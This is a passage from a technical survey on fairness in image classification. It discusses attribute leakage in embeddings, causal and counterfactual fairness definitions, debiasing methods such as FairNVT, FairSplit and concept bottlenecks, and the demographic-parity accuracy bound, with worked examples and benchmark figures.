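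A probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on what can be recovered from the embedding, because a better probe might recover more. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues varied the probe on COCO, a one-layer probe reached 68.8% accuracy and a two-layer probe 71.0%, while further layers made no real difference. Linear erasure methods, which remove particular directions from an embedding, can guarantee that linear probes fail, but not that more complex ones do.

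### Noise and masks in vision transformers

Recent methods often start from a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses attention to weigh how much each patch matters to the others. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds two small sets of trainable layers to a frozen transformer. One produces an embedding for the task, and the other produces an embedding for the protected attribute. The method adds random noise to the protected embedding, joins it to the task embedding, and passes the result to the task classifier. During training, it also directly penalizes the demographic parity gap.

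Accuracy at predicting smiles in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute, rose from 89.6% under plain training to 93.1%. The demographic parity gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points and the equalized odds gap from 5.2 to 2.5. Much of the improvement did not require hiding anything, since the penalty alone, without the noise or the second embedding, cut the demographic parity gap to 11.1 points and the equalized odds gap to 1.4.

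The probe tests for the same task are more revealing:

| Embedding given to the probe | Accuracy in predicting gender |
| --- | --- |
| Protected embedding, without noise | 99.0% |
| Protected embedding, with noise | 51.7% |
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Both joined, as the classifier receives them | 52.1% |
| Both joined, with 50 draws of noise averaged | 92.5% |

The 52.1% figure is low because the probe is weak, not because gender has been almost completely removed. The joined embedding contains the task embedding unchanged, so a probe that ignored the noisy half would reach 68.3%. Because the method draws new noise each time, Tang and colleagues also tested averaging it away. Anyone who can run the same image through the network 50 times and read and average the embeddings can recover gender in more than nine cases out of ten.

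*Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks regions of the face instead. Its method, Fair-GDMS, first trains a transformer to predict gender well and the target label badly. The regions this model attends to most should be informative about gender but not about the target. Fair-GDMS masks those regions and blends the masked features into a second transformer, which makes the final predictions.

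For hair color in CelebA, a plain transformer had an accuracy of 90.2% and an equalized odds gap of 27.6 points. Fair-GDMS raised accuracy to 92.3% and cut the gap to 11.7 points. When the researchers trained its first model only to predict gender, the mask tended to cover the hair, which the second model uses to predict hair color. Rewarding the first model for failing to predict hair color moved the mask away from the hair.

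Although Fair-GDMS uses masks, it also uses gender labels. It sorts images into four groups by gender and target label, uses separate attention parameters for each group, and trains the final model to predict both gender and the target. The separate parameters alone reduced the equalized odds gap to 18.8 points, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement.

### An independent embedding can still be unfair

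Suppose someone did make an embedding fully independent of gender, so that every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity. In the running example, where 70% of women and 30% of men are positive, such a classifier must give the positive label to equal shares of both groups. If it also met equalized odds, both groups would have the same true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), and the shares would be:

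women: 0.7 × TPR + 0.3 × FPR

men: 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR

These are equal only if TPR = FPR, which means the classifier labels truly negative people positive as often as it does truly positive people. So when base rates differ, any useful classifier built on a gender-independent embedding violates equalized odds. Suppose it marks 500 people in each group as positive and makes as few mistakes as that allows. It finds 500 of the 700 positive women, with no false positives. Among men, it finds all 300 positives but wrongly marks 200 of the 700 negatives. The equalized odds gap is 29 points, in addition to the unavoidable loss of accuracy.

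Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make this argument in general form and test it on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They report that most well-known methods failed to remove the protected information, so they used one that came close. On Adult, a standard set of income records, this method reduced the demographic parity gap from 40 points to 4 but raised the equalized odds gap from 28 to 40. On Dutch, another tabular dataset, it raised the equalized odds gap from 5 points to 31. The researchers suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from incomplete removal.

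Independence also holds only for a particular population. An embedding can be independent of gender in a dataset where half of each group is positive. If the classifier is then used on a population where 70% of women and 30% of men are positive, embeddings typical of positive people become more common among women, so the embedding predicts gender again.

Parikh and colleagues also tested a weaker requirement, independence within each value of the target label, which lets the embedding retain the difference in base rates. This requirement implies equalized odds and still holds if base rates change. On Adult, it cut the equalized odds gap to 8 points and reduced accuracy less than full independence did. On Communities & Crime, another of the tabular datasets, the gap rose from 20 points to 28, so the guarantee did not hold for a learned embedding that met the requirement only approximately.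 The requirement can also remove useful information. If one group's patients tend to have more severe disease, aligning the groups gives patients with different severity the same embedding.

### Training that uses the group label

Meister and colleagues recommend methods that take account of the group instead of trying to hide it. Wang, Qinami and colleagues developed one such method, domain-independent training. Images of women and men pass through the same encoder, but each group has its own final classification layer, trained only on that group's images. At test time the method adds the scores from both layers, so it does not need a gender label.

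In the running example, being a woman does not help predict the label among women. The women's layer can still learn that 70% of them are positive, and it adds a constant of about +0.85 (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3) to every score. The men's layer adds −0.85. If the rest of the image contributes the same evidence e in both layers, the total is (e + 0.85) + (e − 0.85) = 2e. Summing the scores helps because the base rates cancel and the prediction depends only on the evidence.

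The researchers first tested this on small photographs in ten object classes. They made 95% of the training images in five classes color and 95% in the other five greyscale, then tested on equal numbers of color and greyscale images. Their second test used 34 CelebA attributes, with images grouped by gender. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it, weighted so that women and men who have the attribute count equally. The adversarial version in the table trains the encoder until the adversary assigns both groups equal probability.

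| Training method | Objects, accuracy | CelebA, weighted precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Repeating images from rare combinations | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Domain-independent | 92.0% | 76.3% |

Adversarial training was worse than plain training in both tests. The likely reason is that ordinary object features carry information about color even when color has no connection to the labels, so removing that information damages the features. In a network trained only on color pictures, a linear probe could use the features to separate color from greyscale images with 82% accuracy. Repeating rare images beat the researchers' own method on CelebA. On the object photographs, repetition worked only when the images were also varied by cropping and flipping. Without that variation, the network memorized the repeated pictures and accuracy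 dropped to 79.2%.

Independent benchmarks support the doubts about adversarial training more clearly than they support group-aware methods. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on tabular and image data, including CelebA and UTKFace. For most methods, a larger fairness weight reliably produced a smaller fairness gap. Adversarial debiasing, which applies the adversary to the predictions, gave scattered results with no consistent relation between accuracy and fairness. LAFTR, an adversarial method that acts on the embedding instead, had the most stable fairness of all the methods during training. A method that directly penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute achieved the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images.

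Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, argue that *FFB* and other benchmarks tuned their models too little. They used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune each method separately on seven image datasets, and selected models by their accuracy in each group. For wavy hair in CelebA, plain training and LAFTR had almost the same accuracy (86.57% and 86.55%) and almost the same accuracy gap between women and men (6.8 and 6.9 points). LAFTR did better than plain training on FACET and worse on a skin lesion dataset. Separate classifiers for each group did not reliably help either, and reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 74.6% on a standard test with birds against misleading backgrounds.

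Tan and colleagues recommend random image distortions, which raised accuracy on all seven datasets but, by their own figures, narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on only two. A direct penalty on the gap in predictions had a larger effect on fairness. For wavy hair, it raised the equalized odds score (higher is fairer) from 81.9 to 93.9 and lowered accuracy by about one point, without trying to hide gender from the network.

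## Which shared features a classifier may legitimately use

A penalty on the gap in predictions limits how differently a classifier treats two groups, but it does not determine which features the classifier uses. A feature is legitimate if there is a good reason to use it despite its correlation with the protected attribute. For example, a hair-color classifier has a good reason to use baldness, but a smile classifier has no good reason to use ties. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the reason can be ethical, legal or both.

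### Why the data cannot settle the question

Hardt and colleagues use two cases to prove that different causes can produce identical data. In the first, 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the positive label. One feature, such as the languages spoken at home, reveals a person's group, and another, such as a driving record, depends only on the label. The most accurate score adds the two features, so a person's group raises or lowers their score, which the researchers liken to profiling. In the second case, income differs between the groups and alone determines how likely someone is to repay a loan, so the most accurate score is income itself.

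The researchers chose the numbers so that group, label and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no one can tell from these three variables whether a score profiles people or measures income. The features help only if someone knows what they mean, because the income figure can equal the sum of the other two features.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove that even after the legitimate variables are specified, no test on the joint distribution can determine in general whether the protected attribute also affects the most accurate predictor through other causal paths. The proof relies on effects that cancel exactly, which many causal analyses rule out by assumption, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors.

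Knowing the causes also does not settle which features a classifier may use. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female than male applicants. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this effect of gender through department choice not unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) treats the same effect as unfair, on the assumption that society discouraged women from applying to certain departments. Both accounts use the same admissions figures and causal route, but they differ over why women chose those departments and whether a university may rely on choices made under such pressure.

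### Four ways to state a judgement

Researchers have developed several formal tools that let a person state which influences are acceptable and then test a classifier against that statement. Suppose a hospital wants to label staff photographs "nurse" or "doctor". Of 1,000 women, 700 are nurses, and of 1,000 men, 300 are. Nurses wear one uniform and doctors another. In both jobs, 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair. A causal graph shows what someone assumes about these influences, with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

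gender → job → uniform → prediction

gender → hair length → prediction

A classifier that uses only the uniform is always right, while one that predicts "nurse" for everyone with long hair is right 64% of the time.

Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions among people who are alike in an allowed feature L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, L = ℓ) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, L = ℓ) for every value ℓ

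*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives a defendant's number of prior convictions as an example of an allowed feature. If the hospital allows the uniform, the uniform classifier passes, because it treats everyone in the same uniform alike. The hair classifier labels 80% of women and 10% of men in each uniform as nurses, a gap of 70 points. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) points out that measuring this criterion requires comparing the groups at every level of the allowed features. With several allowed features, each level may contain few people.

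Kilbertus and colleagues define discrimination using causes instead of rates. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the causal graph contains a path from the attribute to the prediction that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. If the uniform is resolving, the uniform classifier passes this test and the hair classifier fails. Alternatively, the hospital can name hair length as a proxy, a variable that gender influences and that should not affect the prediction. The classifier then passes if the distribution of its predictions is the same whether everyone's hair is set to long or to short, with nothing else about them changed directly.

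These two tools differ in how they treat features that nobody has labeled as a resolving variable or a proxy. If a classifier also uses posture, and posture has neither label, it is forbidden under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, where any route from gender to the prediction is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. Posture is allowed under the benevolent viewpoint, which rules out only routes that pass through a proxy.

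Path-specific fairness applies to causal routes, so it can separate a legitimate and an illegitimate influence on the same variable. Chiappa and Gillam call a decision fair if it would be the same had the person's gender been different along the unfair routes only. Suppose the hospital gives women a differently cut uniform, which adds a direct arrow from gender to uniform. If a nurse's uniform adds 10 to the score for "nurse" and the women's cut adds another 2, Chiappa and Gillam's correction subtracts the 2 and keeps the 10. They say earlier methods also discarded legitimate information about the individual when removing such an effect.

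Counterfactual fairness changes the attribute along every route at once. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. Checking this takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background circumstances from what is known about them.
2. Change the person's group.
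3. Recompute everything that the group influences, including the prediction.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when every causal path from the protected attribute counts as unfair. Even a classifier that perfectly distinguishes nurses' uniforms from doctors' fails this standard, because some of the women who are nurses would have been doctors had they been men, and would have worn the other uniform.

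| Requirement | Classifier using uniform | Classifier using hair length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Fails by 40 points | Fails by 70 points |
| Conditional demographic parity, uniform allowed | Passes | Fails by 70 points |
| No unresolved discrimination, uniform resolving | Passes | Fails |
| No proxy discrimination, hair length as proxy | Passes | Fails |
| Path-specific fairness, hair route unfair | Passes | Fails |
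| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails |

The number of predictions that would change in the counterfactual world depends on how we assume gender affects a person's job. If each person has a fixed inclination toward nursing and gender only shifts the threshold for acting on it, 40% of staff would have had the other job. If changing someone's gender means assigning their job again at random, using the other gender's rates, the figure is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Both assumptions fit the hospital's records exactly, so the records can't show which is correct. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general criticism that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

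Kusner and colleagues also show that a predictor may need the protected attribute to be counterfactually fair. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by color overcharges them. Suppose a person's preference for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that group. To price on aggressiveness alone, the insurer has to subtract the 2 for members of the group, so it needs to know each driver's race.

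### Three positions on what may count

None of these tools determines which features are legitimate. People who decide this tend to start from one of three positions, each of which can be expressed as a choice of resolving variables in Kilbertus and colleagues' framework.

The strictest position bars a classifier from using any feature correlated with the protected attribute. With no resolving variables, avoiding unresolved discrimination becomes a causal version of demographic parity. The best argument for this position is that features and labels can both reflect past injustice. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing links race to neighborhood, and police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a negative label means only that police did not arrest the person. If designers may exempt features that seem relevant, such as neighborhood,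 the classifier's predictions will still reflect that injustice.

The objection to barring every feature that carries information about gender is that this leaves an image classifier almost nothing to use. Meister and colleagues found that even the average color of a photograph carries some information about gender. In the example, the rule would also exclude the hospital uniform, so it would rule out the only classifier that labels everyone correctly.

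A second position is that a classifier may use any feature that helps predict the correct label. Plain training applies this without limits. Equalized odds is stricter, allowing predictions to differ between groups only as far as the true labels do, and its causal version treats the true label as the only resolving variable. Hardt and colleagues argue that the related standard of equal opportunity creates the right incentive, because the company using the classifier bears the cost of poor predictions and can invest in better ones. In their study of 301,536 US credit scores, a lender that met equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 69.8% under demographic parity.

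However, a feature can predict the label without being a good reason for it. In the hospital, 66% of people with long hair are nurses, compared with 37% of people with short hair. Within each gender, hair length doesn't help predict the job, so a classifier that uses it is using it as a proxy for gender. Checking for equalized odds would reveal this, but only if the labels are correct. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that measurements of the target may be unreliable or biased.

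On the third view, a classifier may use only features justified by the purpose of the task. A stethoscope is evidence that someone is a doctor because doctors use stethoscopes, and that reason holds for women and men alike. This view can also allow the protected attribute itself when the task requires it, such as when a caption states a person's gender or a disease differs biologically between the sexes. The main objection is that whoever decides which features are allowed has a lot of power. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional demographic parity lets a decision maker manipulate the result by choosing convenient features, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or legal officers. Publishing the list of allowed features would at least let the people affected dispute it.

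Hair length in a smile detector is the easiest case. It correlates with gender but has no bearing on whether someone is smiling, so it should be excluded under the strictest position and also under one based on the purpose of the task. A designer who accepts any predictive feature would keep it if women smiled more often in the training photographs. Networks do learn to treat hair as a sign of gender. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) found that a gender classifier trained on CelebA did worse on men with a larger visible area of hair.

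It is much harder to decide whether a classifier for CelebA's "attractive" label may use makeup, because the label itself is suspect. Annotators often disagree about who is attractive, so a rule allowing any feature that predicts the correct label has little meaning. If the purpose is to study the annotators' tastes, makeup is relevant evidence. If an employer wants to rank applicants by the score, that purpose needs to be justified, and excluding makeup would still leave the annotators' other preferences in the score.

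For classifying occupations, uniforms and equipment are more legitimate evidence than faces and hair. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for highlighting the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and used it to show that a classifier for doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. The classifier was 82% accurate on test images but misclassified some female doctors and male nurses, so the researchers rebalanced its training set. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) set an explicit rule for the same task. It counted reliance on the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear as bias, but not reliance on clothing or a stethoscope. Treating gender-specific headwear differently from other clothing is sensible, because part of a uniform can indicate gender as well as occupation.

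Of the three positions, only the one based on purpose bars the smile detector from using hair and also lets the occupation classifier use the uniform. It is unclear whether this position allows an attractiveness classifier to use makeup, because such a classifier has no agreed purpose.

### Edited photographs and the role of hair length

An image editor can approximate how a person would look as a member of another group, which nobody can photograph. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) built two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, from the face photograph collections CelebA and LFW. They gave the editor InstructPix2Pix instructions such as "turn the woman into a man" and produced 720 edited pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. They use the term "sex" instead of "gender" because the edits concern visible physical traits.

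Five annotators then judged whether each edit had changed the right traits. Their guidelines listed nine, including facial hair, jawline and skin texture. The researchers added makeup, which they did not consider a sex characteristic, because the editor tended to remove it when making women look like men. They kept pairs that at least three annotators approved, which left 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other annotators found that the edit had changed apparent sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Hair color stayed the same in 96.0% of checks and smiling in 93.8%.

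The decision about makeup affects what the test measures. Some edits change both makeup and physical traits, so a classifier that used makeup could fail the test even if it ignored every physical trait. In effect, what the editor tends to change helped determine that makeup counts as part of sex and hair length does not.

The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. They compared plain training, counterfactual pairing, and their own distillation method. Counterfactual pairing penalizes a network when its outputs differ between a training photograph and an edited version of it. They defined the equalized odds gap as the largest difference between the groups, not the average.

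| Data and method | Accuracy | Predictions changed by editing sex | Equalized odds gap | Predictions changed by editing hair length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, plain training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| CelebA, counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| CelebA, distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |
| LFW, plain training | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 points | – |
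| LFW, counterfactual pairing | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 points | – |
| LFW, distillation | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 points | – |

Pairing made the predictions much more stable when sex changed, but it did not reduce the gap between groups. The gap appears to have grown, though the increases are within the variation between training runs. Earlier studies on tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness could also produce group fairness.

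Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to a trait that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. The hospital graph had an arrow from gender to hair length. If the protected attribute is defined as a set of physical traits, such as a beard and a jawline, there is no such arrow, because having a beard does not cause short hair. Editing only those traits therefore does not change hair length. A classifier that uses hair length can then produce the same output for the original and edited versions of every photograph and still treat women and men differently on average, because more women than men have long hair.

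They prove a bound on the gap for a counterfactually fair classifier. Let x_Y be the part of the image that shows the target, and let x_G and x_G′ be two possible versions of the part that shows hair length. For each true label y and prediction y′,

gap ≤ Σ P(x_Y | y) × max | P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G′) |

The right side is the largest change in prediction that changing hair length could cause, averaged over the images with label y. If the classifier ignores hair length, and no other trait plays the same role, the gap must be zero. If it relies on hair length, the gap may be large but need not be. The theorem assumes that sex and the target label are unconnected, which fits CelebA poorly because blond men are very rare in it.

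The hair-length figures in the table support the explanation more directly. The researchers painted rough strokes on 160 CelebA photographs to lengthen or shorten the hair, and a second image generator turned the strokes into realistic hair. These edits changed 15.3% of predictions under plain training and 20.4% after pairing. When training discourages a network from using one easy cue, the network may rely more on another.

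Their remedy is to train a second network, called the student, to imitate a plainly trained teacher, which relies less on hair length than a paired network does. For each photograph x and its edited version x′, the student has to match the average of the teacher's two embeddings:

target = ½ ( f(x) + f(x′) )

If one entry of the teacher's embedding is 0.9 for the original image and 0.3 for the edited one, the student learns to produce 0.6 for both. Averaging removes the difference caused by the edit, and imitating the teacher makes the student rely on hair less than a paired network does. The version in the table also includes the pairing penalty.

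On CelebA, distillation cut the gap from 47.1 to 13.2 points and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Other methods came close. One makes the embeddings of the two groups similar in distribution. Trained with the edited photographs as extra data, it reached a gap of 14.4 points, with slightly higher accuracy (93.8%) and fewer changed predictions (3.9%). The experiments are stronger evidence that hair length matters than that distillation is the best way to deal with it.

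### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model should make the permitted features explicit. It scores an image on each concept in a named list, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", then predicts the label from those scores alone, usually with one linear layer. A designer can read the list, delete concepts that seem illegitimate, and see how much weight each remaining concept has.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20,792 imSitu photographs of people doing 200 activities. The language model GPT-3 suggested concepts for each activity, and automatic filters reduced them to 1,976 before a final check of how well they fit the images. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, scored how well each concept matched each photograph.

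Choosing which concepts to delete required the same judgements as before. When the researchers trained the model to predict gender, the concepts that counted most toward "male" included a necktie, a surgeon, a football and clay, while those for "female" included a blouse, a nurse, a receptionist desk and a blow dryer. A necktie and a blouse are fairly clear proxies for gender, but a football is useful evidence for some activities, and clay has no obvious connection to gender.

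Deleting concepts also did less than expected. The researchers had a language model rate the concepts for gender bias, removed the 46 most biased and retrained the final layer, but fairness did not improve. They suspect that the new model obtained the same information from other concepts. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an image has a cooking signal t and a gender signal g, and CLIP's scores for two concepts mix them slightly:

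stove = 0.9t + 0.1g

oven = 0.9t − 0.1g

Neither concept is about gender, but subtracting one score from the other gives 0.2g. With over a thousand concepts, a linear layer can form many such combinations, so removing "necktie" accomplishes little.

Small scores had a large combined effect. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The weakest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". They therefore tried setting all but the highest concept scores for each image to zero. They also trained some models against an adversary that predicts gender from the output. The table reports bias amplification, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues used to measure leakage beyond what the labels explain.

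| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network on CLIP embeddings | 44.1% | 8.7 points |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.2 points |
| Concept bottleneck, highest scores only | 43.4% | 7.8 points |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 42.8% | 7.2 points |
| Concept bottleneck, highest scores only, adversarial training | 42.7% | 6.3 points |

The basic bottleneck reduced amplification by only half a point. Tong and colleagues report that their best version reduced it by 28% relative to the ordinary network's 8.7 points. Adversarial training without concepts accounts for more than half of that reduction.

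## How much accuracy independence must cost

Tong and colleagues' least biased model was 1.4 points less accurate than an ordinary network. A better method might avoid some losses of this kind, but not all. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when two groups have different base rates, every classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make at least a certain amount of error.

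### Deriving the bound

False positives raise the number of positive predictions above the number of positive labels, and false negatives lower it. If 700 of 1,000 women have the positive label and a classifier marks only 500 women as positive, it must have at least 200 false negatives. Any false positive would require one more false negative to offset it. So within each group,

error rate ≥ | base rate − rate of positive predictions |

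Let b be a group's base rate and p its rate of positive predictions. The direct distance between the two base rates cannot be longer than a route that passes through both prediction rates:

| b(women) − b(men) | ≤ | b(women) − p(women) | + | p(women) − p(men) | + | p(men) − b(men) |

The middle term on the right is the demographic parity gap, and the terms on either side of it are no larger than the two groups' error rates. Rearranging gives Zhao and Gordon's bound:

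error(women) + error(men) ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

In the running example, the base-rate gap is 40 points, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 40 points. A classifier that marks 50% of each group as positive, with no avoidable mistakes, reaches this minimum with an error rate of 20% in each group. Marking 70% of each group also reaches it, but with no errors on women and a 40% error rate on men. Marking 80% of each group does worse, with error rates of 10% on women and 50% on men.

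The bound therefore doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups, although at least one group must have an error rate of 20% or more. This matters when one group is much larger. If women made up 95% of the people, the most accurate classifier under parity would mark 70% of each group as positive. Its overall error would be only 2%, but it would misclassify 40% of the men.

In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound is tight by constructing a randomized classifier that satisfies parity and is as accurate as parity allows. The construction assumes access to the best unconstrained classifiers. For more than two groups, they compute the minimum by solving a linear program.

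A similar bound for embeddings uses the total variation distance instead of the demographic parity gap. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in how often their embeddings fall within any one region. With equal numbers of women and men, the best possible probe for gender is correct 50% of the time plus half this distance. If that probe were correct 60% of the time, the distance would be 20 points, and any classifier built on the embedding would have error rates for women and men that add up to at least 40 − 20 = 20 points. If the embedding were fully independent of gender, the minimum would be 40 points. A single probe's accuracy can't establish such a minimum, because a better probe may exist.

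### The bound and published results

Zhao and Gordon experimented on Adult, a dataset of income records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. They trained one plain network, and several others against an adversary that predicted gender. The third column below is the base-rate gap of 19.7 points minus the parity gap.

| Training | Parity gap | Minimum summed error | Actual summed error |
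| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Adversary, weight 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 |
| Adversary, weight 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| Adversary, weight 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 |

The bound is a minimum for total error, not for the extra error that fairness causes. The plain network already made more errors than the bound requires at exact parity, and nearly closing the parity gap added only 2 points of error. Raising the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 then added another 6.5 points but narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. The bound also rose by only 0.4 points, so most of that added error probably came from the training method.

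*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting the "attractive" label of CelebA images, which has a base-rate gap of 40.0 points between women and men. The paper's own method, FairSplit, separates an embedding into a part used for prediction and a part that holds information about gender. It scored each classifier's ranking of the images by average precision.

| Method | Parity gap | Minimum summed error | Average precision |
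| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 52.8 | none | 84.5% |
| Adversarial training | 45.9 | none | 84.9% |
| Direct penalty on the gap | 20.4 | 19.6 | 80.6% |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 21.7 | 80.4% |

FairSplit's parity gap of 18.3 points means its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 40.0 − 18.3 = 21.7 points, an average of almost 11% per group. Average precision doesn't convert into an error rate, so the table doesn't show how close FairSplit came to that minimum. For each method, the researchers reported the version with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of plain training's average precision on validation images. Allowing a larger loss of precision might have produced a smaller gap.

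The bound does not require any loss of accuracy in the first two rows, because their parity gaps exceed the base-rate gap. Plain training had amplified a 40-point difference in the labels to 52.8 points in the predictions, and the bound allows a method to remove the extra 12.8 points without losing accuracy. Adversarial training removed about half of them and had slightly higher average precision, though the increase is within the variation between training runs. When a study reports better fairness with no loss of accuracy, its method may therefore have removed only amplification.

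Shkabrii and colleagues also tested how the loss of accuracy depends on the base-rate gap. They predicted smiling in CelebA from fixed CLIP features and resampled the images so that the gap in smiling rates between women and men ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. They kept the share of smiling faces, the share of women, the number of images and FairSplit's settings constant.

| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, plain | Parity gap, FairSplit | Minimum summed error, FairSplit | Loss in average precision |
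| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 24.7 | 6.7 |

Average precision under plain training stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% throughout, so the task did not become harder. FairSplit's accuracy loss grew because the method had to move its predictions further from the labels. This is good evidence that the base-rate gap causes the accuracy loss, though it comes from one method and one easy task.

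### Biased labels and equalized odds

The bound counts errors against the recorded labels, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose half of each group merits the positive label, but annotators wrongly gave it to 200 of 1,000 women and wrongly withheld it from 200 of 1,000 men. The recorded base rates would be 70% for women and 30% for men. A classifier that was right about everyone would satisfy parity, but its error rates against the labels would sum to 40 percentage points. The bound still holds, but the accuracy loss it measures here is disagreement with the annotators.

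The bound also doesn't apply to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, the requirement that both groups have equal error rates.

Real classifiers are imperfect, however, and satisfying equalized odds can make them considerably less accurate. The ordinary classifier in the running example finds 90% of the positive women and 80% of the positive men. If the images contain too little evidence to find more of the men, the classifier can equalize these rates only by missing more of the women.

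### Why removing shared features can cost more

Zhao and Gordon's bound depends only on the labels, and a classifier can reach it only with exact information about whom to misclassify. An image classifier has to infer the labels, and removing shared features makes that harder.

In the earlier moustache example, the base-rate gap was zero, so the bound doesn't require any errors. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a person has a moustache. If it gives the negative label to the 120 men who have one, only 30 of whom are positive, and the positive label to everyone else, it correctly labels 660 of the 1,200 people, or 55%. An embedding independent of gender can't include moustaches, so accuracy drops to 50%.

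Removing the feature causes the loss of accuracy, rather than parity itself. The moustache classifier marks 100% of women and 80% of men as positive. Someone who knew each person's gender could switch a random fifth of the women to the negative label, producing exact parity and leaving accuracy at 55% on average. Relabeling women at random is a strange way to treat them, but the example shows that equalizing the rates of positive predictions can reduce accuracy less than using an embedding without gender information.

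### Estimating the attainable trade-off

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, distinguish two curves that show the highest possible accuracy at each level of unfairness. The label-space curve describes an ideal classifier with access to everyone's target label and protected attribute, which no method can outperform. The data-space curve describes the best classifier that can be learned from a given set of images. Additional data may make results between the two curves possible.

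For demographic parity, the bound gives the label-space curve of the running example. With two equally sized groups, the highest possible accuracy is 80% plus half the parity gap, so it rises from 80% at exact parity to 100% at a gap of 40 points.

The data-space curve has no such formula, so Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate it with a method called U-FaTE. It trains an encoder to maximize

(1 − λ) × dependence(embedding, target label) − λ × dependence(embedding, protected attribute)

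The dependence measure captures both linear and nonlinear relationships. For equalized odds, U-FaTE computes the second term among images with the same target label. A small classifier trained on the finished embedding then gives one point on the curve, and repeating the process with other values of λ between 0 and 1 gives the rest.

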